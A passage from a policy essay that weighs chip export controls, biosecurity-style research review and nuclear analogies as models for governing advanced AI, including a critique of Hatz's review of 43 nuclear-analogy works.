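Lowering the limit solves one problem, but inspectors would have to watch many more machines, including some owned by universities and ordinary businesses. After ten halvings, the limit would be about a thousand times lower, and the chips would have lost much of the scarcity that made them worth controlling. Al Ramiah and colleagues also admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly those built into chips, are not ready to use.

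Events since 2024 have exposed both limits of the chip controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, yet Chinese developers remain close behind, and several publish their models' weights. The gap might have been smaller without the restrictions, so its size does not show that they failed. In June 2026 the American government also used its export powers on two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that officials no longer thought controlling chips was enough.

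Chip controls are still among the better tools because they work before a model exists. They are most useful to a government that has a plan for the extra time, and they need to be combined with strong protection for model weights.

### What biology offers instead

Governments cannot count germs the way they count uranium, so they have relied more on controlling research. They review experiments before scientists begin, restrict some publications and attach conditions to grants. Harris notes that Israel and Denmark require approval before certain kinds of research, that the American Society for Microbiology's journals check manuscripts for security risks, and that companies that make DNA to order have agreed to screen orders.

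Review in advance suits AI fairly well, because there are no weights to steal before a training run. In the H5N1 case, the viruses already existed when the American advisory board became involved. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so reviewers would not have many to consider.

Developers cannot reliably predict what a new AI model will be able to do, whereas a flu researcher who wants a virus to spread more easily at least knows which trait to watch for. In an essay summarised by *Issues in Science and Technology*, the biosecurity scholar Sam Weiss Evans objects to biological rules aimed only at known threats, because new dangers are likely to come from the unknown. Evans wants researchers and officials to pay attention to security throughout a project. For AI, this would mean reviewing a model again during training, before its developer uses it internally, and before release.

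In one way, controlled publication is easier for AI than it was for the flu papers. An AI company can let people use a model without giving them the weights, and it usually wants to keep the weights secret anyway. But a company's secrecy also hides problems from reviewers. A sensible rule would restrict access to the weights of dangerous models and require developers to disclose test results and incidents.

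Funding conditions are the part of the biological model that applies least well to AI. Universities depend on federal grants, but the leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing a research grant would have little effect on them. A government could refuse to buy a company's products, but that would matter only to a company that earned a lot from government sales.

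Other biological rules apply no matter who funds the research. Denmark's law regulates the research itself, and the Cambridge ordinance of 1977 covered every laboratory in the city that worked with recombinant DNA. Harris recommended making American oversight of dangerous research mandatory too, both inside and outside government. These laws are a much better model for AI than grant conditions. But they do not bind developers in other countries, so a government that adopted one would still need an agreement with its rivals.

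### The argument over analogies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for articles and reports in English, and added others from their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear experience. She left out works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

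She sorted the works into four problem areas. Some were about the early years of a powerful technology, including Szilard's secrecy and the plans of 1946. Others were about rivalry and strategy between countries, and a third group was about international institutions and agreements. The newest group was about domestic safety rules, such as those on accident reports and the liability of nuclear operators.

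Critics of the analogy have a strong case. AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled the bomb from early on. Software that keeps changing is also harder to monitor than uranium, which inspectors can measure. Experts still disagree about the risks of AI, but the power of an atomic bomb was clear after Hiroshima. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds that AI models spread cheaply once their weights become available, and that traditional treaties may be too slow.

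These differences could make the analogy harmful as well as useless. A government that thinks of AI as a kind of uranium may concentrate on guarding chips and neglect to protect hospitals and power grids, which criminals could attack with a model that is already public. It may also expect a treaty before the conditions for one exist. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They see no comparable understanding about AI among the major powers.

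Hatz replies that few of these objections matter if people use the analogy for purposes other than copying institutions. It can supply concepts. One group of researchers combined models of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The analogy can also provide warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. And it can widen the range of options, because an international monopoly on the most dangerous AI work sounds less far-fetched to someone who knows that the American government considered one for atomic energy. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would clearly fail for AI.

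This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that the advice drawn from that history is sound. Hatz selected works that drew lessons from the nuclear case, so her review could not measure how often the comparison misleads people. A wider range of options may also include bad ones. Some writers have used the same history to argue for a Manhattan Project for AI, or for threats to sabotage a rival's AI systems, modelled on nuclear deterrence.

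The critics' objections hold against copying an institution whole, but Hatz is right that the comparison raises useful questions. Iraq's undeclared uranium is a good reason to register chips at the factory. Engineers would still have to determine whether inspectors can then read a chip's log without learning its owner's secrets, because that cannot be settled from nuclear history.
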